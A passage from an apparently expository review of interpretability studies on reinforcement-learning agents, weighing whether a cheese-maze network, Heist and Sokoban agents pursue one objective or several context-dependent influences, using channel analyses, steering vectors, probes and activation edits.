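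Turner replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of ordinary computations that are not themselves motivations. On this view, the cheese-seeking motivation is whatever computation in the network draws the mouse toward a location that normally matches the cheese's, and it includes channel 55. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but a single planner would also contain a cheese-seeking motivation in this sense, so finding one does not show that the network has several independent influences.

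Differences between the channels would be better evidence. Mini and colleagues told the same reader that different channels seem to start computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to have an effect only in certain parts of the maze. Ulisse Mini also estimated how strongly the network's output depends on particular activations, and found signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

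If that is right, even the pursuit of cheese consists of several influences. But a planner could also combine several imperfect estimates of the cheese's position, each most useful in a different part of the board. One test would be to set each channel to zero in turn, in the same few hundred mazes, and check which decisions change. Shard theory would have much stronger support if each channel affected a different group of mazes and those groups resembled different training situations. If the channels all affected the same close decisions, they would look more like redundant copies of one signal.

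### Channels that favor a direction

The ARENA project worked backward from the output to find where the network goes wrong in unfamiliar mazes. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes could not explain the difference between the two moves.

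Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed sharply between the two mazes. Rotating the pair gave eight mazes. The channel's activations summed to about 36 in the two where the way to the cheese was up, and to no more than 10.4 in the other six. Channel 73 did the same for moves to the right.

The author then looked at decision squares in random 25×25 mazes where one of these totals was above 30. For channel 73, the results were:

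| Position of the cheese | Right leads to the cheese | Mouse prefers to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the top-right 5×5 | 98% | 98% |
| Outside it | 33% | 98% |

The mouse therefore moves right equally reliably in both groups, but outside the training region this usually takes it toward the corner rather than the cheese. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is in the top right. The author noted this but did not correct for it.

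To check that channel 121 causes upward moves, it was set to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, up from 40 percent with the unmodified network. The modified network succeeded where the original had failed in 15.7 percent of the mazes, and failed where the original had succeeded in 3.5 percent.

This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upward. It is weaker evidence of why the mouse misses the cheese, since almost anything that discourages upward moves should help the mouse reach cheese at the bottom. A more informative test would place the cheese outside the training region but up from the decision square. If setting the channel to zero made the mouse miss that cheese more often, the channel would look like a general signal to go up rather than the source of the error.

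The author hypothesizes that many components each push for a particular move, and that the last layers add up these pushes. In familiar mazes, the components favor moves toward the cheese. In unfamiliar ones, some favor moves toward the corner, and the mouse follows whichever total is larger. The author guessed that the network first learned to go to the corner, then to the cheese, and that training ended before the older tendency had disappeared. This account is close to the context-dependent description.

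The same channels could also belong to a planner with one objective. After comparing the cheese with the corner, a planner would still need some activations near its output to represent "up" or "right". The high values in channel 121 occur only around the mouse's position, and the mouse nearly always moves in the direction they favor. This would be expected if the channel carried a decision made earlier in the network. The earlier layers would then cause the wrong turn.

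No small set of channels seems to control the outcome. When the author zeroed the sixteen channels that seemed most important for telling the original two mazes apart, the mouse's preferences changed a lot, but it still went to the cheese.

### Actions and value estimates

The network's other output, the value estimate, might also reveal an objective. Researchers call the part that chooses actions the actor and the part that estimates value the critic. If a single objective governed the whole network, the actor should generally choose actions that lead to positions to which the critic assigns high values.

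Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated which parts of the image affected the estimate most, and found that the wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin.

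In levels where the agent ran through a passable end wall, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor that shared the critic's objective would have stopped there or come back. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Both are proxies for reaching the coin, and they almost never conflicted in training.

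This disagreement arises even though the actor and critic in this architecture share every layer except their last. It shows that training can leave one network with two standards that conflict in new situations. But the critic only helps to train the actor, and the trained agent does not use it to choose moves. The actor could still have a single objective that differs from the critic's. Langosco and colleagues state explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

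The same issue affects one conclusion of *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*. The layer where nearby cheese had the largest effect feeds into the value estimate, so the study suggests that this layer encodes the value of being close to the cheese. But the layer also feeds into the action probabilities, so its activity might instead reflect the choice of a move.

A natural test of the maze network is to place the mouse at a decision square and check whether its most probable move leads to the neighboring square with the higher value estimate. Mini and colleagues mentioned work on the agreement between these two outputs when they published the first write-up, but they reported no results there or in the later paper. Frequent disagreement would show that the value estimate is a poor guide to what the mouse pursues. Agreement even in unfamiliar mazes would make a shared objective more plausible,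 although the outputs could also agree because they use the same features from their shared layers.

In a related project, *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value estimates inside the actor, using the video game Pong instead of the maze. They mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic were separate networks, and reasoned that an actor might need an internal estimate of value to choose its moves. Since one player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, they trained probes to find a quantity that takes opposite values when the same moment is seen from each player's side.

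The probes found something that resembled value in the critic's late layers, while in the actor they detected which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Dumas and colleagues could find value in the actor only by training probes directly on the critic's estimates. Such a probe might succeed by combining facts about the ball that predict the score, so its success does not show that the actor uses an estimate of value. They did not measure the accuracy of any probe. The critic also rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed a player, which left little variation in value for a probe to detect.

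## Editing activations to weaken or redirect the agent's goals

Changing the activations and watching what the mouse does is a better test of what affects its choices than probing, because probes can find information that the network never uses. Mini and colleagues edited activations to make the mouse ignore the cheese, to draw it toward the corner, and to send it to squares they had chosen. They take the success of these edits as further evidence that the network has several goals. That inference depends on whether the edits change the mouse's goals or only what the network registers about the maze.

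### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues made these edits in the layer that contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse at the start square in both. The cheese vector is the difference between the two sets of 32,768 activations:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

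They then put the cheese back and let the mouse move. At every step they added α times the cheese vector to the layer's activations, and the remaining layers computed a move from the result. Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector. The network's parameters and the vector stay the same wherever the mouse goes. Researchers call an activation difference used this way a steering vector.

The online write-up by Mini and colleagues illustrates the calculation with a layer of two activations. The activations are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). Subtracting this vector at the start square gives (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). These are exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the mouse has to behave as if the cheese were gone.

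Elsewhere in the maze, subtracting the vector may not have the same effect. Suppose the mouse has moved and the activations are now (0, 0) with the cheese present. Subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1). If the activations at this square would also be (−1, −1) without the cheese, the edit has again erased the cheese from the activations. If they would be (0, −1), the edited activations match neither the maze with the cheese nor the maze without it, and their effect on the later layers is unpredictable.

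How often the second case arises depends on how much the mouse's position changes the cheese's effect on the activations. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighboring positions, so a distant mouse probably has little effect on the activations around the cheese. If so, subtracting the vector nearly erases the cheese's effect by simple arithmetic. The edit is least trivial when the mouse is close to the cheese.

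One reader took this further, pointing out that subtracting the difference from the picture itself would remove the cheese. The reader expected the same subtraction to work at every layer that is still mostly decoding the picture, and to stop working where the network starts planning its moves. Turner had tried subtracting the vector at every available layer, and chose this one because its results seemed interesting. Comparing all the layers would be a useful test of the reader's idea, though the subtraction could fail at a layer for reasons other than planning.

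### What happens when the vector is subtracted or added

Mini and colleagues compared the network's move probabilities at the decision square in 100 mazes before and after subtracting the cheese vector. The edit lowered the median probability of moving toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving toward the corner rose substantially, while the probabilities of other moves, such as staying put or turning back, stayed about the same. The edit noticeably raised the probability of moving toward the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005.

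Adding the vector had no effect. The team first hypothesized that the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more. There was room for an increase, because the original probability was 0.81 or lower in half the mazes.

Peli Grietzer proposed instead that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the picture. In his account, subtracting the vector removes the signal to later layers that cheese is there, while adding it strengthens a signal that was already strong.

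Grietzer's hypothesis predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The vector from seed 0 had no effect in the maze from seed 3, but it made the mouse ignore the cheese in the maze from seed 795, which has different walls but the cheese in the same position. After trying other pairs, the team had the impression that a vector often transfers if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, horizontally and vertically.

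The team also checked that subtracting the vector does not just disrupt the network. When they added random numbers of similar size to the activations, the mouse's preferred moves became incoherent. This control is fairly weak, because random numbers differ from a cheese vector in many ways besides being unrelated to cheese. The failed transfer to seed 3 is a better control, because the team used a real cheese vector for the wrong place and the mouse still behaved normally.

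Turner later tried the method on the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, after predicting with 80 percent confidence that it would visibly work on at least 7. It clearly worked on all but two. It failed on the size-1 network, which never goes out of its way for cheese and so has no such behavior to remove, and the size-2 result was ambiguous for much the same reason.

Two of these networks behaved in ways that erasing the cheese does not explain. In the size-14 network, subtracting the vector made the mouse weakly avoid the cheese, whereas a mouse that could not detect the cheese would be indifferent to it. Turner suggested using a smaller coefficient for that network. In the size-6 network, adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in the maze from seed 0, so the lack of effect from adding it does not hold for all such networks.

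### The top-right vector

Turner built a second steering vector from Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when a path leads all the way there. Like the first, it is computed from two pictures with the mouse at the start square, but here the cheese stays in place and the walls differ. One picture shows the original maze, and the other adds a corridor that lets the mouse get farther up in the top right. The top-right vector is the activations for the modified maze minus those for the original. (The formula in the main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues reverses the subtraction, which is probably a misprint, since their appendix agrees with Turner.) The idea worked at the first attempt, which Turner had given a 30 percent chance.

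In the maze from seed 0, where the unedited mouse stops well short of the corner, adding the top-right vector makes it go all the way up. Over 100 mazes, adding the vector raised the probability of the move toward the corner at the decision square, but subtracting it did not lower that probability. The cheese vector, by contrast, works only when subtracted.

The strength of the edit matters less than one might expect. In the maze from seed 0, applying half the vector had a minor effect and applying the whole vector had a strong one. At five or ten times the vector, the mouse still behaved reasonably, but at twenty times it tended to go down and left. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and it had none in the 3×3 maze from seed 1.

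Top-right vectors transfer between mazes more easily than cheese vectors do, but not perfectly. The vector from seed 0 drew the mouse to the top-right corner in the maze from seed 2. In the maze from seed 28, it seemed to push the mouse up and then right without quite getting it to the corner. When Turner applied the vector from seed 1's tiny maze in a much larger one, the mouse navigated competently to the middle of the board. This is probably because small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, so the vector may have marked a place there. If so, it represents a location rather than a general instruction to go to the top right.

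If adding the vector raised the priority that the network gives the top right, as Mini and colleagues suggest, subtracting it should lower that priority. A reader of Turner's post proposed an explanation that better fits the asymmetry between adding and subtracting, which is that adding the vector creates the illusion of a path to the corner. Subtracting it would then change nothing, because the network did not register a path there in the first place.

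The next block of layers begins with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and would produce this kind of asymmetry. Suppose an activation is 2 when there is a path to the corner and 0 when there is none, so the vector's value there is 2. In a maze without such a path, adding the vector gives 2, but subtracting it gives −2, which the ReLU turns back into 0, the same as before the edit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the activations from before the ReLU also bypass the block and rejoin the network after it, so negative numbers can still affect the mouse's moves.

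Another reader pointed out that the network might use information about the path to compute a separate attraction to the top right. Subtracting that attraction should weaken corner-seeking whether or not there is a path. Subtraction might therefore work if the difference came from a later layer, where the network had already computed the attraction.

### Using both vectors at once

When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both edits took effect, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. This surprised them because training had never required the network to behave sensibly with even one such vector added to its activations. Turner describes the effects as roughly additive, while Mini and colleagues say more cautiously that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere with each other.

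In the size-5 network, each vector works in only one direction, and both of those directions favor the corner over the cheese. At a decision square, the two edits therefore push the mouse the same way. They differ mainly in where the mouse ends up after it has passed the turn-off to the cheese. This is limited evidence that the network has separate controls for cheese-seeking and corner-seeking. Stronger evidence would come from increasing the pursuit of both goals together or weakening both, which these vectors cannot do.

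### Sending the mouse to a chosen square

Mini and colleagues also redirected the mouse by changing a single activation, whereas steering vectors change thousands at once. They picked a square in the maze, found the corresponding place in channel 55, and set the activation there to +5.5 at every step, about nine times the value that normally marks the cheese. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the chosen square.

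The team had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on the maze from seed 0. Even there, the method worked reliably for squares in the top half but less well for those in the bottom half. It hardly worked in the maze from seed 45,874. When a reader asked how often an edit could send the mouse to the other corners of the largest mazes, the team estimated off the cuff that editing about eleven activations would work 50 percent of the time for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right.

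For a more systematic measurement, the later paper uses a score called the normalized path probability. If the shortest path from the start to the target takes *t* steps, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct moves along it:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t).

If the correct moves on a three-step path have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their product is 0.081 and the score is the cube root of that, about 0.43. This score, the geometric mean, is lower than the ordinary average of 0.63 because one very improbable move makes the whole path improbable. Taking the root makes paths of different lengths comparable. If every correct move has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the path has three steps or thirty.

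Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. In the 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven cheese-tracking channels to +1.0.

A small difference in these scores, which are not success rates, can mean a large difference in behavior. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse has only a 1.3 percent chance of making ten correct moves in a row, while a score of 0.695 means a 2.6 percent chance. Its real chance of arriving is higher because it can still get there after hesitating or briefly turning back.

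The score can also be high even when an attempt fails. Suppose the mouse makes nine of the ten correct moves with probability 0.99 each, because they lie along corridors, but takes the correct turn at the only junction with probability 0.05. It almost always goes the wrong way, yet its score is 0.73. The probability at the junction would be more informative about what the mouse prefers than an average over the whole path.

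Placing real cheese on the target square gave higher scores than either edit. Scores were lower for targets farther from the route between the start and the top-right corner. When the team edited the seven channels they considered most effective, the average score was about 0.9 for targets on that route and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from it. The edited network still scored higher than the unedited one at every distance.

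This decline resembles the mouse's tendency to ignore real cheese far from the corner, and it occurs although the edit is equally strong everywhere. The decline would be good evidence for the context-dependent description if the targets differed only in position, but a target far from the route to the corner also requires a longer detour and may be harder to find. The longer detour would make it less attractive even to an agent with a fixed trade-off between the two destinations. Comparing targets that require equally long detours but lie at different distances from the corner would separate these explanations.

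The team's early impression was that the mouse is harder to redirect in small mazes, but later measurements show average scores falling as mazes get larger. Both could be true, because large mazes contain more squares far from the route to the corner, and these lower the average.

### Do the edits change beliefs or motivations?

Editing the maze network's activations may change what it pursues or only what it registers about its surroundings. Similarly, someone who stops going to the kitchen for cake may have lost their taste for it or may think there is none left. Only in the first case would they also ignore a cake in the dining room. Turner speculated that subtracting a vector for reasoning about deception might make an AI system less deceptive. That hope is more reasonable if such edits can change what a system pursues as well as what it registers.

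CatGoddess, the reader who questioned the team's description of channel 55, thought the channel was at least as likely to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should obviously change that belief. "Belief" here can just mean information about the maze that the rest of the network uses.

Turner and Grietzer gave different answers. Turner uses "motivation" for the whole computation that draws the mouse to a target, so changing where the agent thinks the cheese is also counts as changing the motivation. In the post on the top-right vector, Turner similarly defines saying that the network "wants" something as meaning that it "contextually influences the policy to steer towards" that thing, but adds that this description of the vector might be wrong.

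That usage doesn't settle the question about the network. Moving the real cheese also changes the computation's target, but few people would say it changes what the mouse wants.

Grietzer's answer is a testable claim about how the network works. If each cheese-tracking channel is what Grietzer called a "perceptual gate" to its own slightly different cheese-seeking computation, the channels carry information about the cheese and also determine which influences become active. Editing different channels should then redirect the mouse in different kinds of maze. The scores of 0.647 and 0.695 do not test this, because editing more channels would also help if they were all copies of one signal.

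The cheese vector tests more directly whether the edit affects beliefs or motivations. If the vector reduced the mouse's interest in cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is. It works only when the cheese is near its original position, which suggests that it changes what the network registers there.

Mini and colleagues also compared the edited network with an unedited network in the same maze with the cheese removed. The mouse's preferred moves were practically the same in the mazes from seeds 0 and 12, and in the maze from seed 795 when the team used the vector from seed 0. They differed in the maze from seed 7. In the team's experience, matches are common and only a few mazes are like seed 7, but they give examples of each rather than a count. They conclude that hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete description of what the vector does.

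The matches favor CatGoddess's interpretation. If subtracting the vector produces the same moves as removing the cheese, we don't need to suppose that it also changes how much the mouse wants cheese. The mismatch in seed 7 is weak evidence for a change in motivation, because the way the vector was computed could have caused it. That maze is only 5×5, so the mouse is never far from the cheese, and the mouse's position is more likely to alter the cheese's effect on the activations. A vector computed at the start square may then erase the cheese imperfectly at other squares. Evidence for the motivational interpretation would have to show that the mouse still registers the cheese in its original location but no longer goes to it. A probe on the later layers of the edited network could test whether they still contain information about the cheese.

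In a second comment, CatGoddess accepted that motivations must consist of simpler operations and that changing the agent's beliefs can redirect it. But CatGoddess objected that if a more capable agent makes complicated plans, it may be impossible to tell which false belief would lead it to do a particular thing, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. CatGoddess suggested that editing the agent's values, if it has a part that contains them, might give more reliable control. The team agreed that redirecting an advanced AI system by changing its beliefs was not very practical, and said the main interest of the work was in learning how training produces motivations.

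The belief interpretation also limits what the edits can add to the behavioral evidence. If subtracting the cheese vector amounts to hiding the cheese, it shows only what the mouse does when there is no cheese, which can also be tested by removing the cheese from the maze. Similarly, setting an activation in channel 55 is like moving the cheese, but with a weaker effect. These experiments are good evidence of where the network stores the cheese's location and that later layers use it, but much weaker evidence of how those layers weigh the cheese against the corner.

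### Why separate adjustments fit a single objective

Mini and colleagues list the steering results in support of their view that the network pursues several goals. But one can adjust the terms of a single objective separately too. A reader of Turner's post suggested a utility function that, at the cost of a good deal of simplification, shows how. The mouse values being far to the right (*x*) and far up (*y*), and gets a bonus for cheese:

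U = x + y + 10 × [found cheese].

The bracket equals 1 if the mouse finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. As an invented example, suppose the cheese is on a square where *x* + *y* = 34, so finding it is worth 44. The best square the mouse can reach in the top right has *x* + *y* = 40, and a path to the extreme corner would raise this to 50. Suppose also that the edits change only what the network registers about the maze, not the utility function.

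| Edit | Value of going to the cheese's square | Value of the best top-right square | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 40 | Cheese |
| Subtract cheese vector | 34 | 40 | Top right |
| Add cheese vector | 44 | 40 | Cheese |
| Add top-right vector | 44 | 50 | Top right |
| Subtract top-right vector | 44 | 40 | Cheese |

The fixed utility function reproduces all four results, including both asymmetries. Subtracting the cheese vector removes the bonus, and adding the top-right vector makes a better square seem reachable. The opposite edits have no effect, because the mouse already expected the cheese to be there and had no path to the better square that could be removed. Combining the two effective edits gives the corner a utility of 50 and the cheese's square 34, so the mouse goes to the corner.

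Although the function accounts for the four results, it is not a good description of the mouse. For example, it ignores the number of steps to each destination, while the real mouse is less likely to take the route to the cheese when that route is longer. The context-dependent description also accounts for the results, if one influence responds to signs of cheese and another to signs of a path to the top right. Being able to adjust the two tendencies separately therefore rules out only a network in which changing one would always disrupt the other. The write-up notes that the network could have been like that. If it had used the cheese to work out where the top right was, conflicting signals about the cheese's position might have ruined its ability to get through the maze.

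Edits of intermediate strength could distinguish the two descriptions better. If an agent has a fixed trade-off between the cheese and the corner and a discount factor *g*, halving the value of the cheese shortens the longest detour the agent will make for it by ln 2 / ln(1/*g*) steps in every maze, or about 6.6 steps when *g* = 0.9. If the agent maximizes expected value, making it only half sure that the cheese is there would have the same effect, so the test does not depend on whether the edit changes a belief or a motivation.

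One could therefore subtract a quarter, a half and three quarters of the cheese vector in a few hundred mazes and measure how long a detour the mouse will still make for the cheese. Subtracting half the vector need not halve the cheese's value, but if the mouse makes a fixed trade-off, the reduction should be about the same wherever the cheese is. If the same edit shortened the detour the mouse would accept by two steps for cheese near the corner and by fifteen for cheese near the bottom, the strength of the cheese's influence would depend on its location, as the context-dependent description predicts. The experimenter would first have to check that the edit weakens the signal equally in both places.

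## Agents with more targets, more training or the ability to plan

If the cheese-maze network turns away from the cheese only because it is small or narrowly trained, we can learn little about other agents from its behavior. A reader raised this objection in 2023, below the analysis by Peli and Alex, and predicted that a better agent would just find the cheese. The reader also predicted that as agents improve, describing them as planners with a single goal becomes simpler and more accurate than describing them in terms of shards, perhaps even before they reach human-level ability.

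### Whether a stronger agent would find the cheese

Turner's main reply was that a version of the network with a quarter as many channels in each layer still masters the training mazes. Most of that version's convolutional layers have about a sixteenth as many weights, because the number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its incoming channels times its outgoing ones. The original network evidently has more capacity than the training mazes require.

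Turner added that Ulisse Mini had retrained networks with the same architecture and seen similar behavior. But a few retrained networks may not show how much the result varies. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze where earlier agents had seemed to prefer color to shape. They concluded that the agents learn to detect the goal object through one color channel of the image, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Changing only the random seed used in training could change an agent's preference.

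The reader also asked whether a larger network with a different architecture could learn an explicit path-finding algorithm such as A*, which explores possible routes until it finds the shortest. Turner thought this was practically ruled out without substantially changing the architecture, but added that a shard-based agent can also choose moves by predicting their consequences. On this view, finding an agent that plans would refute shard theory only if its plans served the same objective in every situation.

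The reader proposed a test using DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm with three networks: a world model that predicts how the game will continue, a critic, and an actor that chooses moves. The actor takes the world model's internal state as input but runs no hand-coded search when choosing a move. The original network got the cheese in 69 percent of mazes. The reader would bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent trained on the same mazes would get it more than 90 percent of the time in the test mazes, and at one to four (a 20 percent chance) that it would do so more than 99 percent of the time. Turner gave no numerical odds but would have been "somewhat surprised" by the first result and "very surprised" by the second. Nobody seems to have published a result.

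The two disagreed less than the argument suggests, since even the reader thought near-perfect cheese-finding was unlikely. If the agent found the cheese more than 99 percent of the time, "go to the cheese" would be an almost complete description of it. We could conclude much less from a rate of 85 percent, because the failures could come from a fixed trade-off, competing influences or poor navigation. DreamerV3's training data would have the same ambiguity. In large mazes, its world model would never be trained on what happens when the mouse reaches cheese at the bottom of the board.

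The reader also proposed changing the training mazes. If the cheese appeared in both the top-right and bottom-right corners during training, the reader expected the agent to find it nearly everywhere. Turner guessed that when such an agent missed the cheese, it would end up far to the right, either high or low. They disagreed less about a version with 25 possible cheese squares scattered over the whole maze, which Turner thought had a good chance of producing something closer to an agent that seeks cheese everywhere.

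The mouse's mixed behavior probably depends on where the cheese appeared in training, since other agents became reliable cheese-seekers when they saw enough cheese away from the corner. This is only limited reassurance, because scattering the cheese relies on the designer already knowing that its location is the misleading feature.

There is also some evidence that the existing network can respond to cheese in unfamiliar places. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* reports that placing cheese in each of the other three corners of an empty maze, or near the center, changed the mouse's preferred moves near the cheese. So although the mouse tends to ignore cheese at the bottom of ordinary mazes, it is not completely unable to respond to cheese there.

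The study's maps of preferred moves are stronger evidence for this than its probes. An empty 15×15 maze has only 225 possible pictures without cheese, one for each position of the mouse, but 50,400 with it. Half the probes' examples had no cheese, so the same few pictures probably recurred many times, and a probe using hundreds of activations could have learned to recognize them. That would not explain why a single activation was enough in one of the middle layers. The maps don't depend on the probes, but they come from one network in one size of maze.

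### Three keys and a gem

For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarized online in 2026, a student trained a network on Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent has several visible targets. The agent has to reach a gem that may be behind as many as three locks. It must collect the blue key first, then the green and then the red, because each opens the way to the next. The network had five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. After about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, it averaged a reward of 9.99 out of a maximum of 10.

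The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks. Three arms each held a key, and the fourth held the gem. The keys were useless there, and the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93 percent of the time.

Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed which item the agent took. In a late convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made it take the green key first in 94 percent of runs, while subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in only 52 percent. The agent still navigated competently, though it more often collected nothing when the offsets were extreme. Much smaller changes worked in an earlier layer, where adding 0.3 led the agent to the red key in 75 percent of runs. The gem was hardest to select from the later layers, but an offset in the first layer sent the agent to it in half of runs.

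The thesis attributes this to a mechanism it calls spatial gating. Some channels have strongly negative activations over the parts of the maze that the agent still needs to visit. When the agent collects an item, the activations around it rise toward zero. During one level, one channel's average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Raising every activation would therefore make an early stage of the level look like a later one, in which the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

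To test this, the student set activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze, leaving the maze unchanged. The agent went to the fourth arm every time. When the student shuffled the items, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough for this to work every time, and leaving out just one of the 13 could reduce the success rate by up to 25 percent.

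This result is good evidence that negative activations mark places worth visiting. The thesis also describes them as suppressing future objectives, but that fits the test less well. If they suppressed the agent's interest in an arm, setting them to zero should have made the arm more attractive. The test also doesn't explain why the agent prefers blue to green, because the edit worked whichever item was in the arm.

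The offset results only partly fit the proposed mechanism. If higher activations indicate a later stage, larger positive offsets should shift the agent's target from green to red and then to the gem. In the late layer, however, the agent went for the red key after a negative offset. The student was unsure why and acknowledged that it is hard to predict which offset will select which item. Other caveats are that the offsets push activations outside their normal range, most of the results come from one saved copy of the network, and the study covers one game and one small architecture.

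The Heist network also seems to represent its targets differently from the cheese-maze network, in which Mini and colleagues found channels dedicated to the cheese. The student put each of the four items in turn at the end of the same corridor and compared activations as the agent approached. The same channels responded to all four items, but at different levels. As the agent moved, a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way for every item, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two layers. The first layer did have specialized channels, including five that identified the blue key with over 90 percent accuracy, so the two networks differ mainly in the later layers, where Heist's four targets share channels.

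### One goal with stages or several goals

The fixed order could come from a single goal with four stages, or from separate attractions to the keys and the gem whose relative strength depends on which items are still visible. The agent might also want only the gem but treat every key as necessary for reaching it. In training, a key always came with a lock, so nothing distinguished wanting keys for their own sake from wanting them to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues' agent that collected surplus keys raises the same problem.

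In ordinary levels, these accounts predict the same behavior. The picture shows which keys remain, so even a network without memory can follow the sequence by responding to the keys that are left. The predictions should differ when a green key is nearby and the blue key is far away. An agent following a strict sequence should still take the blue key first, whereas an agent with competing attractions should sometimes take the green one. One could check whether most of the 7 percent of runs that did not start with the blue key had this layout. One could also let the agent continue after it took the blue key in the maze without locks, and see whether it collected the other two keys before the gem.

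The offset experiment is somewhat at odds with fully separate key-seekers, because one number changes the target and the agent can still navigate. This looks more like a shared navigation process with a changeable target. But the situation still determines which target the process uses, so the result also fits the looser form of the context-dependent description.

### How researchers found plans in Sokoban networks

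Neither the cheese-maze study nor the Heist thesis established that its network plans ahead. The best evidence of internal planning in similar agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Most of the networks in these studies are Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs (DRCs), which are convolutional like the cheese-maze network but also have memory. In the standard version, three layers run three times before each move, and their activations carry over to the next move. DRCs learn by trial and error, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters, just over a third as many as the cheese-maze network. It solved 99.3 percent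 of new levels of the kind used in training.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans by training a probe on the network's activations for individual squares. The probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes trained on the picture of the board instead of the activations did much worse, so the network itself must have computed much of the route.

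The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced an impossible route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as we would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

The researchers tried to change the agent's plan in levels that had a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's route succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of cases, and edits to a box's route in 56 to 81 percent. Random vectors of similar size succeeded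 in at most 34 percent.

These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar edits on difficult standard levels and changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. The figure was 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success. The network seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. When the edits stopped, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

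In a later paper, the team found that it could read the plan directly from the network's channels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe channels in which a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box there in a particular direction. The network builds a plan in four steps:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path.
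2. Other filters extend each piece one square at a time, turning mainly when the path cannot continue straight ahead.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

To check that the network relies on the 59 path channels, they erased what those channels had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recompute it from the current picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3 percent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

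### Whether the plans serve one objective

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, because it plans internally and has a learned measure of value. In the 2024 paper, the team had reported with low confidence that the network did not explicitly search, since they had found no representation of how good each plan was. The 2025 paper describes two routes competing by the strength of their activations. If that strength counts as an evaluation of the route, the network searches in a limited sense.

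Even then, its measure of value differs from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step in training, but the activations along a path do not weaken as the path gets longer. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and it usually takes the first route to connect. The team used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In one level with two equally good routes, the agent's choice came from a slight bias in the weights toward pushing down instead of right.

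The agent's preference for short routes is a side effect of how plans grow inside the network, though it would look like part of the objective to someone watching the agent play. A similar planner in the cheese maze might start paths from both the cheese and the corner and follow whichever connected to the mouse first. Its choices would depend on path distance even if it assigned no values to the two destinations. Such planning would not by itself explain why cheese closer to the corner attracts the mouse more when the path distances stay the same.

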